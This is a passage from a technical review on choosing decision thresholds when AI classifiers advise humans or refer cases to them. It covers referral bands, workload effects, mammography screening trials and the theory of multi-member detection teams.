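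The condition for the first member's best belief is the aid's equation in another form. A first member who wanted to help the team would multiply η by (F₁ − F₀)/(D₁ − D₀). A selfish first member has no reason to make that correction, but a particular wrong belief about how common signals are changes η by the same factor, so the member acts as if trying to help the team.

The last member wrongly assumes that the first shares their belief about how common signals are. If the last member correctly put the figure at 70%, they would expect the first, who puts it at 62%, to answer "signal" more readily than the first does. They would then give too much weight to a "no signal" verdict. The last member's overestimate of how common signals are partly offsets this.

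Well-chosen wrong beliefs lower the last member's error rate only slightly. In *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades*, Seo, Raman and colleagues (2018) report a rate of 21.86% with the best such beliefs and 22.14% when both members have correct beliefs. If the two could set their thresholds jointly, and the last knew the first's error rates, the lowest possible rate would be about 21.74%. The wrong beliefs therefore achieve about 70% of the improvement that full coordination would.

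Seo and colleagues also let the members differ in sensitivity, and assumed that the last member does not notice the difference. If the first member has the better evidence, the pattern stays much the same. If the last member's evidence is much better, the last member should instead lean towards the less likely state. This member gives the first member's verdict too much weight because they assume that the first's evidence is as good as their own, and a more moderate belief limits the harm from this mistake.

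Seo and colleagues fit the best beliefs with the Prelec function, a prospect-theory formula for how people distort probabilities. When the first member has the better evidence, the fitted curves raise the error rate by at most 0.09 percentage points above the minimum, compared with 0.39 points for true beliefs. When the last member has the better evidence, the fitted curves raise it by up to 1.87 points, compared with 0.60 for true beliefs. They conclude that an AI should advise when it has better evidence than the human, and should perhaps make the final decision when its evidence is worse.

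That conclusion is hard to accept as a design rule. The Prelec function can describe people who exaggerate small probabilities or people who play them down, depending on one parameter. According to prospect theory, people usually exaggerate them. That tendency suits an adviser, but in the case where the fit is good, the last member needs to play them down. The argument also requires a last member who cannot learn how reliable the adviser is. A user who knows the aid's hit rate and false-alarm rate has nothing to compensate for and does best with the true odds. The designer can also set the aid's threshold directly, without having to find an adviser whose mistaken belief happens to help.

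The results apply more naturally to users who choose their own advisers. Seo and colleagues let the last member choose the first member from two candidates, one with the most helpful belief and one who knows the true odds. The last member, whose own belief about how common signals are may differ from the candidates', uses that belief to judge them both. When the two members' evidence is equally good and the last member holds the belief that is best for the final decision, the last member always wrongly picks the candidate who knows the true odds. When the last member has much better evidence than the candidates, they pick the right one.

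## Setting the threshold of an AI classifier that advises or refers cases

Most AI classifiers give each case a probability that it contains a signal, so a designer can choose both where to put a threshold and what happens on either side of it. In *advice*, a human decides every case after seeing the AI's output, as in the tandem pairs so far. In *referral*, the AI decides the clear cases alone, answering "no signal" below a lower threshold and "signal" above an upper one, and a human decides the cases in between. Referral saves human time, which the coupled equations do not account for.

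### Accepting advice or solving the case alone

Time matters in advice too, because a busy user may not examine every case. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a user who sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 unit, a wrong one loses β, and solving the case takes effort worth λ. Suppose the user is right with probability a when solving, and the AI's confidence q is the true probability that its answer is right. Then accepting earns q − β(1 − q) on average, and solving earns a − β(1 − a) − λ. The user should accept whenever

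q ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

If users never make mistakes, solving the problem themselves takes half a unit, and a mistake loses one unit, they should accept the AI's answers when its confidence is at least 75%. With the same values, users who are right only 80% of the time should accept them when its confidence is at least 55%.

Under this rule, the AI's accuracy matters only for the answers the user accepts. Suppose two classifiers report their confidence accurately. The first is right 90% of the time on half of the cases and 74% on the rest, and the second is right 95% and 60% of the time. The first is more accurate overall (82% against 77.5%), but the perfect user accepts only the more accurate half of each classifier's answers, so the team earns 0.65 per case with the first and 0.70 with the second.

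Bansal and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected utility instead of their own accuracy. The table shows some of their results for linear classifiers, with a perfect user and the values above. The first four data sets are real, and the researchers constructed the last to illustrate the idea. Realised utility is what the team earned once the right answers were known.

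| Data set | AI's accuracy | Expected utility | Realised utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths | 88% → 88% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| German credit | 75% → 74% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| FICO credit | 73% → 48% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Reoffending | 67% → 50% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Constructed | 86% → 69% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

Expected utility rose in ten of twelve comparisons across two types of classifier, but realised utility fell in all eight comparisons on real data. For FICO credit and reoffending, the final value of 0.500 is what a perfect user gets by solving every case, so training had turned a useful classifier into one whose advice the user should always ignore.

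Bansal and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a general mismatch between what training optimises and how people measure success. Their formula suggests a more specific cause. For an accepted answer, it uses the probability that the classifier gave to the truth instead of the actual payoff. If a confidence of 80% is accurate, accepting the answer gives the user an average payoff of 0.6, which is better than the 0.5 from solving the case themselves. Under the formula, accepting is worth only 0.36, so training favours a classifier that reports low confidence in such cases. The same problem affects every answer with a confidence between 75% and about 85%.

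The basic idea still holds despite this problem, but the gains on real data look small. Bansal and colleagues searched exhaustively for the linear classifiers with the highest realised utility, using two features per data set. On new cases, the gains were 0.005 for hospital deaths and 0.007 for reoffending. On the two credit data sets, these classifiers did slightly worse than the ordinary ones.

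Later field data cast doubt on the assumption that people follow a single, stable rule for accepting an AI's advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of its positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. A threshold chosen for the average radiologist in the first year would therefore have suited few of them, and even fewer a year later. Agreement rates can't show whether the radiologists had learned when to trust the AI or had become less careful, though patient mortality did not change.

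A user who solves a case can also take the AI's answer into account. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) compares three options on X-rays from 324 patients: the AI's probability, a radiologist's probability from the image alone, and a radiologist's probability after seeing both. The two options with a radiologist carry the same charge, so hiding the AI's output saves nothing and makes sense only if seeing it would worsen the radiologist's judgement.

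### Which cases the AI should refer

In referral, the designer makes the choice that Bansal's user makes. Let p be the AI's probability that a case contains a signal, and C_FA and C_M the costs of a false alarm and a miss. D and F are the human's hit rate and false-alarm rate on referred cases, and r is the cost of the human's time per case. The expected costs of the AI's three options are:

- answer "no signal": p × C_M
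- answer "signal": (1 − p) × C_FA
- refer the case: r + (1 − p) × F × C_FA + p × (1 − D) × C_M

The band ends where referring costs the same as one of the automatic answers:

lower threshold = (r + F C_FA) / (D C_M + F C_FA)

upper threshold = [(1 − F) C_FA − r] / [(1 − F) C_FA + (1 − D) C_M]

Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the human finds 90% of signals with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a review takes time worth a twentieth of a false alarm. The AI should then answer "no signal" when the probability of a signal is below 1.1%, answer "signal" when it is above 46%, and refer everything in between. The upper threshold is below one half because the human would miss a tenth of the signals among the referred cases, and misses are much worse than false alarms. If human time becomes more valuable, the band narrows around 9.1%, the best single threshold for the AI alone, and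 it disappears when the time for a review is worth about 0.77 of a false alarm.

If human time is free, the lower threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, is η × F/D, and the upper one is η × (1 − F)/(1 − D). These are the equations for a human with an aid, with the roles reversed, because the human's verdict now supplements the AI's evidence. Even a "signal" from the human would not justify acting when that evidence is below the lower threshold, and even a "no signal" would not justify holding back when it is above the upper one.

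Murić and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, limit the number of reviews instead of assigning a penalty to each one. They assume that the AI's probabilities are accurate and that the reviewer is never wrong. Reviewing a case then prevents an error with probability min(p, 1 − p), the chance that the AI's own answer would be wrong. If all errors count equally, the best policy is to review the cases closest to 50% until the limit is reached. The review band runs from r to 1 − r, where r is the probability that reviewing the last case within the limit prevents an error.

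The best band is different if the goal is a high F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of "signal" answers that are correct and ignores correct rejections. The best single threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 score the classifier can reach, so it is never above 50%, and the band may be lopsided. Murić and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at each of 900 pairs of thresholds, with most of the AI's probabilities close to 0 or 1. With a fifth of the cases reviewed, the highest F1 was about 0.93, and each further review added less. A little review quickly raised the share of "signal" answers that were correct, while the hit rate improved more gradually.

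Their formal objective, however, is to maximise true positives within the budget. A system that answered "signal" to every case would achieve the maximum without any reviews. The simulations avoid this solution only because they never set the upper threshold below 50%. Murić and Minton mention that a designer could count all correct decisions instead, and the symmetrical band above maximises that count within the budget.

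A designer could also train the classifier and the referral rule together, so that the AI becomes most accurate on the cases that no human will check, but this is computationally difficult. Murić and Minton cite a 2023 proof by Mozannar and colleagues that finding the best linear classifier and referral rule together is NP-hard in general.

### When more referrals make the human less accurate

The formulas for the band treat the human reviewer's error rates as fixed. But widening the band gives the reviewer more cases and less time for each, which can raise the error rate on every case in the band. The band and the error rates then depend on each other.

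Suppose the AI processes 100 cases per shift and both kinds of error are equally bad. It has a 50% chance of being wrong on each of 10 cases, 30% on each of another 20, 15% on each of another 20, and 2% on each of the remaining 50. The table ignores time and shows what happens if the AI refers its most doubtful cases first and the human's error rate rises with the load.

| Cases referred | Human's error rate | Human's errors | AI's errors | Total errors |
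|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 10% | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 100 | 35% | 35 | 0 | 35 |

The AI should refer 30 cases. An engineer who measured the human's error rate as 5% on a quiet day would refer 50. The engineer would expect 3.5 errors per shift, but there would be 11.

Remeasuring does not necessarily solve the problem. With 50 cases referred, the human is wrong 20% of the time, so the engineer stops referring the 20 cases on which the AI is wrong only 15% of the time. With the remaining 30, the human is wrong 10% of the time, so the 20 cases seem worth referring again. If the human's error rate rises steadily between the two loads, the engineer could settle at 40 cases, where the human and the AI are equally good on the last case referred. But the total there is 8.5 errors. Comparing the human with the AI one case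 at a time ignores the fact that an extra referral also makes the human worse on all the others.

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, solve this problem for a batch of cases. They define a *referral index* for each case, which is the expected cost of the AI's best answer minus the expected cost of referring the case at a given load. Their procedure is:

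1. Choose a load and look up the human's hit rate and false-alarm rate at that load.
2. Compute the referral index of every case in the batch.
3. Select as many cases as the load allows, taking the highest indices first, and add up their indices.
4. Repeat for every possible load and use the one with the highest total.

They prove that this gives the lowest expected loss for the batch, assuming that the human judges each case without seeing the AI's evidence and infers nothing from the AI's decision to refer it. A designer needs only the human's two error rates at each workload and does not have to model how the human thinks.

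Kaza and colleagues then tested the procedure with people. Participants saw moving objects on a simulated radar screen and had two minutes to classify each batch as hostile or not, using a decision tree. Following the tree correctly gave a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. In a first experiment, the researchers estimated error rates for batches of 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects. The results were close to those of a simple model in which people take about 12 seconds per object, so they finish ten, and the computer assigns random answers to the rest. Accuracy in this task therefore seems to fall mainly because people run out of time.

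In a second experiment, the AI used a simpler tree, with a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 18%, on batches of 30 objects. Fourteen people worked with two referral policies. One used the referral index, and the other sent seven objects chosen at random. Costs were significantly lower with the index (p < 0.001). In simulations with other costs and error rates, they were at least 15% lower with the index than with random referral.

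The experiment compared the procedure with choosing objects at random, so it shows that referring doubtful cases is worthwhile but does not isolate the benefit of allowing for load. In the simulations, a third policy also referred the most doubtful cases but kept the load the same for every batch, and it did almost as well as the full procedure. An employer could therefore give reviewers a steady workload with little loss, although choosing that workload still requires knowing how accuracy falls with load. The estimates of that fall are probably too small, because Kaza and colleagues excluded ten of the 28 participants in the first experiment for completing less than 55% of the objects, and such people would suffer most from a wide band.

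### AI advice in medical imaging

In medical imaging, researchers often choose an AI's threshold by looking at the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools nine studies of how accurately AI detects breast cancer. Three set the threshold to match a human reader's specificity (100% minus the false-alarm rate), two maximised Youden's J, and four used a cutoff recommended by the vendor or built into the model. None of these rules accounts for what a radiologist will do with the AI's output.

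Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is highest where the likelihood ratio equals 1, so maximising it means assuming that η is 1. In a screening programme with 131 healthy women for every woman with cancer, this treats a missed cancer as 131 times as bad as a false alarm, regardless of how bad anyone thinks each error is.

*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI's threshold affects the people who use it. Six radiologists read 375 chest X-rays with the same AI at a lenient and a strict setting, a month apart, and each time read them without AI first. The researchers had chosen both settings based only on the AI's own performance. For lung opacities, the strict setting reduced the AI's own false-alarm rate from 61% to 45% and its hit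 rate from 97% to 93%.

The large change in the AI's threshold had very little effect on the radiologists' decisions. With the AI's help, they raised 604 false alarms at the strict setting and 676 at the lenient one, a difference of 72. In the unaided readings from the same sessions, they had already raised 579 and 640, a difference of 61. The AI's help therefore added 25 false alarms at the strict setting and 36 at the lenient one, and it added 27 hits at each. The study concludes that the strict setting improved the radiologists' specificity without a significant loss of hits, but most of the difference in false alarms was already present in the unaided readings.

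One reason may be that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. When looking for fluid around the lungs, they did worse with the strict AI's help than the AI did alone. Their hit rate was 87% and their false-alarm rate was 12%, compared with 90% and 3.5% for the AI.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* measured how an AI's threshold affected a whole eye-screening workflow. Human readers worked with the AI on photographs of the retina, and disagreements went to arbitration. For age-related macular degeneration, raising the AI's target hit rate from 95% to 99.5% raised the workflow's hit rate from 85% to 94% with one set of readers, and from 92% to 97% with another. Specificity fell from about 99% to 97%, and the average number of human readings per image rose only from 1.04–1.07 to 1.10–1.17.

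A lenient AI was workable in this workflow because people corrected its false alarms far more often than its misses. At the original setting, they corrected 64% to 94% of its false alarms for macular degeneration but only 3% to 30% of its misses. Under the aid's equation, the threshold should be more lenient in this situation. For retinal vein occlusion, where the AI already found over 99% of cases, the same change added less than one percentage point to the workflow's hit rate.

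### Leaving mammograms unread

Breast screening suits referral because cancer is rare. An AI can rule out the least suspicious mammograms and leave radiologists far fewer to read. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between a threshold for the AI alone and one for the pair. The researchers applied an open-source AI called Mirai to 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Radiologists had read every mammogram, so the researchers could check whether radiologists had found the cancers that the AI ruled out. The table shows the results at three thresholds.

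| AI's threshold | Mammograms ruled out | Cancers among them | Of these, found by radiologists | Cancers radiologists missed among the rest | False recalls avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 129 | 2,444 |
| 0.10 | 63,927 (56%) | 123 | 75 | 100 | 4,109 |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 66 | 5,803 |

Youden's J selects the threshold of 0.20. Bernstein and colleagues looked for a threshold that would not increase the total number of cancers missed by radiologists and the classifier together. They assumed that radiologists with fewer mammograms to read would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in the mammograms they still read, which gave a threshold of 0.05. They stress that the 30% is only an illustration.

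By the table's figures, at a threshold of 0.05 radiologists would have to find 23% of the cancers they had missed to make up for those the AI ruled out. At 0.10 they would have to find 75%. At 0.20, finding all 66 would still leave 75 more missed cancers than before. Leaving the first 41,127 mammograms unread loses one cancer detection for every 1,371 readings saved, while raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 loses one for every 323.

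Radiologists do have a reason to recall women more readily after triage, because cancer is more common among the remaining mammograms. There are 131 mammograms without cancer for each one with it before triage, but only 44 after triage at a threshold of 0.20. A radiologist who knows this should divide their own threshold by about three. They would then find more cancers but also cause more false recalls among the remaining women, which would offset part of the reduction in the table.

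If the AI and the radiologists had made independent mistakes, ruling out cases at 0.20 would have lost about 185 detections instead of 141. The loss was smaller because the radiologists missed 37% of the cancers that the AI ruled out, compared with 17% of all the cancers. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. When an AI rules cases out at a fixed threshold, correlation between the AI and the radiologist helps on diseased cases and hurts on healthy ones. Ideally, the two would miss the same cancers and raise false alarms about different healthy women. The reverse is true if the AI instead sends suspicious cases straight to recall.

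*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest field test of a two-threshold system, covering 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists normally read each examination. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal". For the most suspicious ones it had a "safety net", which alerted a radiologist only if they had already judged the examination unsuspicious. The designers set both thresholds from the AI's scores on older German data, aiming to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. They therefore based the thresholds on workload and alert frequency, without measuring how radiologists would respond.

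After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was slightly lower with the AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, sometimes after seeing its tag, so the comparison depends on how well the adjustment removed the resulting bias.

The safety net avoids many needless alerts by waiting for the radiologist's first assessment. Of the 3,959 examinations that triggered it, only 2,233 required an alert. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 examinations where they rejected the alert, so the data can't show whether the threshold was too strict or too lenient.

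Radiologists still read the examinations tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower. In the AI group, 20 of the 154,891 tagged examinations led to a cancer diagnosis. That figure may understate what radiologists would find if they didn't see the tag. In the control group, where the AI's output was hidden, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that it considered normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference, but if the tag made radiologists look less carefully, they would miss more cancers in the tagged examinations, and automation would seem safer than it is.

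OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which Elías-Cabot and colleagues had an AI label low-risk examinations normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the others with AI support. According to the abstract reproduced by the Institut national du cancer, France's cancer institute, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8%, which was over the trial's limit for showing that the new strategy was no worse. Detection and recalls rose by almost the same proportion, which could have happened because the radiologists lowered their thresholds for the remaining examinations or because they had AI support on them.

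In the Swedish MASAI trial, the threshold determined how many people read an examination. One radiologist read those with an AI score from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women while reading workload fell by 44%. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) later reported that, among 105,934 women, the rate of cancers appearing between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The trial is stronger evidence than the German comparison because it assigned women at random. It supports the whole arrangement, including the AI's help to the readers, but it tested only one cutoff, so it can't show whether 10 was the best score at which to add a second reader.

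### When the same threshold means different things

A threshold chosen well for one clinic may not suit another. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* applied a single cutoff, chosen by Youden's J, to images from several manufacturers' machines. The AI flagged 23.5% of examinations from Siemens machines but only 5.0% from Philips machines. It did not flag 16 cancers that routine screening had found, and 12 of those were on Philips images. Radiologists who had learned how much an alert or its absence meant on one manufacturer's machines would have the wrong contingent cutoffs for another's.

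A clinic can reduce this problem by setting the threshold with its own data. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a study of five British screening services in which researchers chose a separate threshold for each service to allow for differences in its patients and in how its readers worked together. Although this choice took account of the workflow, the first phase of the study still compared the AI's own accuracy with that of the first human reader.

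Software updates can also change which cases a threshold selects. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the AI version used in MASAI with a newer one. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version gave 87.1% the top score of 10, and the newer version gave 93.5% that score. A clinic that kept MASAI's rule after the update would therefore send more of these cancers to two readers. Of the cancers that appeared between screenings, which radiologists had missed or could not yet see, both versions gave about 45% a score of 10.

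## Teams with several decision-makers

An AI and two radiologists may all judge the same mammogram, and the clinic then needs a rule that turns three verdicts into one decision. The best thresholds in such a team depend on one another, as those of a human and an aid do. Suppose each of N members judges the case from their own evidence and votes "signal" or "no signal", and a fixed rule combines the votes. A vote is *decisive* if the team's answer would change when that member voted the other way. A wrong vote in any other case does no harm. If the others keep their thresholds, the best threshold for member i is therefore

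η_i = η × P(vote i is decisive | noise) / P(vote i is decisive | signal)

This equation extends the aid's equation to a larger team. In the aid's equation, F₁ − F₀ and D₁ − D₀ were the probabilities that the aid's output would be decisive for a harmless bag and a dangerous bag, respectively. As before, the members' evidence must be conditionally independent.

Two members, a and b, can combine their votes in two useful ways. Under the AND rule the team answers "signal" only if both do, and under the OR rule it answers "signal" if either does. Papastavrou and Athans give the conditions for both:

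AND: η_a = η × P_F(b) / P_D(b) and η_b = η × P_F(a) / P_D(a)

OR: η_a = η × (1 − P_F(b)) / (1 − P_D(b)) and η_b = η × (1 − P_F(a)) / (1 − P_D(a))

Under AND, a's vote affects the team's decision only if b votes "signal". A signal is more likely in those cases, so a should be more lenient than a lone detector. Under OR, a's vote affects the decision only if b votes "no signal", so a should be stricter. The factors for these two adjustments are the same ones that set a human's thresholds after an alert and after no alert. A human in a tandem knows the other verdict and applies the matching factor, while a member of a parallel pair doesn't know it and has to assume the verdict that makes their own vote count.

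The next table shows what this means for members with a d′ of 1, when signals and noise are equally common and the two errors are equally bad. The figures are calculated from the equations.

| Arrangement | Cutoffs | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 0 | 30.9% |
| Two members, AND or OR | 0 for both | 30.9% |
| Two members, AND | −0.51 for both | 27.1% |
| Two members, OR | +0.51 for both | 27.1% |
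| Two members in tandem | 0 for the first, −0.81 and +0.81 for the last | 25.8% |
| Three members, majority vote | 0 for all | 22.7% |

Two members of a parallel pair of this kind gain nothing from each other if they keep the cutoffs they would use alone. Under the AND rule, the team's false alarms fall, but its misses rise by the same amount. The whole gain therefore comes from moving the thresholds, whereas in a tandem most of the gain came from the human's two cutoffs, and moving the aid's threshold added little.

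A majority of three needs no correction in this balanced case, because a vote is decisive when the other two disagree, and they disagree equally often for signals and for noise. More generally, a rule may require at least L "signal" votes out of N. A vote is then decisive when exactly L − 1 of the others vote "signal", and for equal members with equal thresholds the condition becomes

η_i = η × [P_F^(L−1) × (1 − P_F)^(N−L)] / [P_D^(L−1) × (1 − P_D)^(N−L)]

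Counting votes is the best rule only if the members are equally good and use the same threshold. Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors*. The combiner adds ln(P_D/P_F) for each "signal" vote and ln[(1 − P_D)/(1 − P_F)] for each "no signal" vote, where P_D and P_F are that member's detection and false-alarm rates, and answers "signal" if the total exceeds ln η. A more reliable member's vote therefore changes the total more.

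### Why equal members may need unequal thresholds

The best thresholds for two members can differ even when the members have equally good evidence and the same role. Tenney and Sandell gave an example in 1981, in the paper that first analysed this kind of team. Their unusual cost function added a large extra penalty if both members sent the same message and the final decision was wrong. Tsitsiklis points out that this penalty gives the members a reason to send different messages, so the example does not show what happens when only the final decision matters.

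Tsitsiklis therefore constructed an example with no such penalty. In it, signals and noise are equally common, both kinds of error are equally bad, and each member sees one of three readings.

| Reading | Probability if noise | Probability if signal | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 33% | 0.42 |
| Middle | 20% | 33% | 1.67 |
| High | 0% | 33% | Unlimited |

The only real choice is how each member should vote on a middle reading. The best team uses the OR rule with one lenient member, who votes "signal" on middle and high readings, and one strict member, who votes "signal" only on high ones. This team is wrong in 21.1% of cases, compared with 22.2% if both members are strict and 23.6% if both are lenient.

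The OR conditions show why the two members should treat a middle reading in opposite ways. A member with a strict partner has a threshold of 1.5, which is below the middle reading's value of 1.67, so this member should treat the reading as a signal. With a lenient partner, the threshold is 2.4, so the member should not treat the same reading as a signal.

The example uses three separate readings to make it easy to follow, but Papastavrou and Athans note that smooth ROC curves can produce the same result. They derived a test for whether two equal members would do better with slightly different thresholds. For example, two members under the AND rule might each have a false-alarm rate of 30% and a hit rate of 70%, with η equal to 1. The team's false-alarm rate is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If one member's false-alarm rate moves to 20% and the other's to 40%, the team's rate falls to 8%. The team's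 hit rate also falls, but by only about 0.2 percentage points if the ROC curve is straight in that region. If the curve bends, the member who becomes stricter loses more hits than the other gains, and a sharp enough bend makes equal thresholds better.

With normal distributions, the curve evidently bends enough. Irving and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection*, proved that two sensors with independent Gaussian evidence can do as well with the same rule as with different ones. Giving the members different cutoffs therefore can't improve on the cutoffs of −0.51 and +0.51 in the first table.

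Papastavrou and Athans proved that, for two identical members, using equal thresholds where different ones are better raises the probability of error by at most 0.04. The largest increase, from 18.6% to 22.6%, occurs with noise in 61% of cases and a particular set of three readings. In relative terms, equal thresholds can double the number of errors, but only as the best possible error rate approaches zero.

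Giving every team member the same threshold makes the design much simpler, which usually justifies the loss in performance. To compute the error rate of 20 members with 20 different thresholds, a designer has to add up more than a million combinations of votes. With equal thresholds, only the number of "signal" votes matters, so there are only 21 cases to add up.

In large teams, making all members share one threshold adds almost no error. As the number of members N grows, the error probability falls roughly like e^(−rN), and Tsitsiklis proved that a single shared threshold achieves the best possible rate r. The result covers only the rate, so two teams with the same r could still differ by a constant factor, and one might make twice as many errors as the other at every size. The absolute difference still shrinks towards zero, because both error rates do.

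The best shared threshold may differ from the one each member would choose alone. Tsitsiklis gives an example in a version of the problem that caps one error rate and minimises the other. The team does far better if members report only a rare reading that one of the states never produces than if each votes for whichever state their reading slightly favours. Its reliability can also improve faster as members are added, by a factor with no upper limit, so a team whose members each follow their own best guess could need hundreds of times as many people to become equally reliable.

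One rule is also not enough when there are more than two possible states. With three states and yes-or-no votes, a large team may need up to three groups, each with its own rule. In Tsitsiklis's symmetrical example, a member can usefully ask only "is it state A?", "is it B?" or "is it C?", and each question leaves the other two states indistinguishable. The best arrangement assigns a third of the members to each question.

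Earlier work had shown that members lose nothing by using thresholds, but not that a best set of thresholds always exists. Sanjari and colleagues proved that it does for members with independent and equally good evidence, under some conditions on its distribution. In a finite team, the best thresholds may differ from member to member, and a lottery can assign them as long as the combiner knows the result. With infinitely many members, identical rules are optimal, and the same rules are nearly optimal in a large finite team. Sanjari and colleagues measure this by the rate at which errors fall, so the warning about constant factors applies here too.

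### Who should decide last

The 25.8% for the tandem and 27.1% for the parallel pair illustrate the earlier result that a well-run tandem never does worse than a parallel pair. If one member of a tandem is better than the other, it seems natural for the better one to decide last, because the final decision uses all of the last member's evidence but only a yes or no from the first.

Papastavrou and Athans showed that this is not always right. In their example, the weaker member has three possible readings. One favours a signal by five to one, one favours noise by five to one, and the middle one favours neither. The better member has four readings, with likelihood ratios of 5.1, 1.9, 0.7 and 0.18. The table gives the team's probability of error when both members use their best rules.

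| | Better member decides last | Weaker member decides last |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| η = 0.4 | 17.9% | 18.3% |

When η is 1, the weaker member should decide last. This member either has fairly strong evidence to follow or has none and can follow the better member's verdict, so a yes or no is almost all the help they need. In the reverse order, the weaker member has to report "signal" or "no signal" even without evidence, and the better member can't tell that vote from one based on evidence.

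When η is 0.4, misses matter more. The better member's most suspicious reading should now clearly outweigh a reading for noise from the weaker member. If the better member's reading is mildly innocent and the weaker member has no evidence, the team should still answer "signal". A single yes or no from the better member can't support both rules, so the better member should decide last.

The best order also depends on the number of possible messages. In this example, adding a third message lets the weaker member report all three readings exactly. The better member should then decide last even when η is 1, and the error rate falls to 19.7%.

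These differences are small, and Papastavrou and Athans consider it sensible to let the better member decide last by default. But they could not put a limit on the relative loss from doing so. In another example, putting the better member last leads to five times as many errors as putting that member first, although at most 0.6% of cases go wrong. For normal distributions of equal width, their numerical work suggests that the better member should always decide last, but they found no proof. They did prove this for exponential distributions. In that case, if the better member goes first, the other should accept every "signal" verdict, so the tandem becomes an OR rule. An OR rule gives the same result in either order, so the team can always do at least as well with the better member last.

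When an AI is twice as sensitive as the human, a human who decides last adds at most 3% to the AI's d′, according to the earlier figures for unequal pairs. If the human advised and the AI decided, the gain could be 8%. A human who insists on making the final decision therefore gives up most of what their evidence could add, even if they use the AI's advice perfectly.

With three members, no structure is always best. Two members can each advise a third, or the members can form a chain. The two-adviser structure can use six thresholds and the chain five, while a parallel vote has four, including the combiner's. The two-adviser structure never does worse than the parallel vote. Earlier numerical studies suggested that it also does better than the chain, but Papastavrou and Athans found counterexamples even for three identical members. With one kind of evidence, the chain is better when η is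 2.2 and worse when it is 1. With another, the chain is better at every η. The chain can also be better in the extreme case where the final member has almost no evidence, because the two-adviser structure then becomes a parallel pair with a combiner, while the chain becomes a tandem.

### When hearing earlier votes does not help

Members of a panel often vote in turn and hear the votes before theirs. Hearing the earlier verdict produces the gain in a tandem, but it may not help a voting team. Rhim and Goyal (2014), in *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion*, studied members with a shared goal who vote one after another under a rule that needs L "signal" votes out of N. If their evidence is independent and equally good, the best thresholds are the same whether the votes are public or secret.

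A majority vote of three shows why. Suppose the first member votes "signal". The vote is evidence, so the odds against a signal change from η to η × P_F/P_D. But it also counts towards the majority. The team now needs only one more "signal" vote, so the remaining two members are working under an OR rule, which multiplies their thresholds by (1 − P_F)/(1 − P_D). The result is

η × [P_F / P_D] × [(1 − P_F) / (1 − P_D)]

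If the first member votes "no signal", the same two factors appear in the opposite order, because the remaining pair now works under an AND rule. The threshold is also the same in a secret vote. A first vote of "signal" makes a signal more believable but also makes the next "signal" vote more consequential, and for equal members these effects cancel exactly.

Rhim and Goyal's proof for larger teams assumes that the first voter uses the same threshold in public voting as in secret voting. They proved this assumption for two members and confirmed it numerically for up to nine. Hearing only some of the earlier votes doesn't help either.

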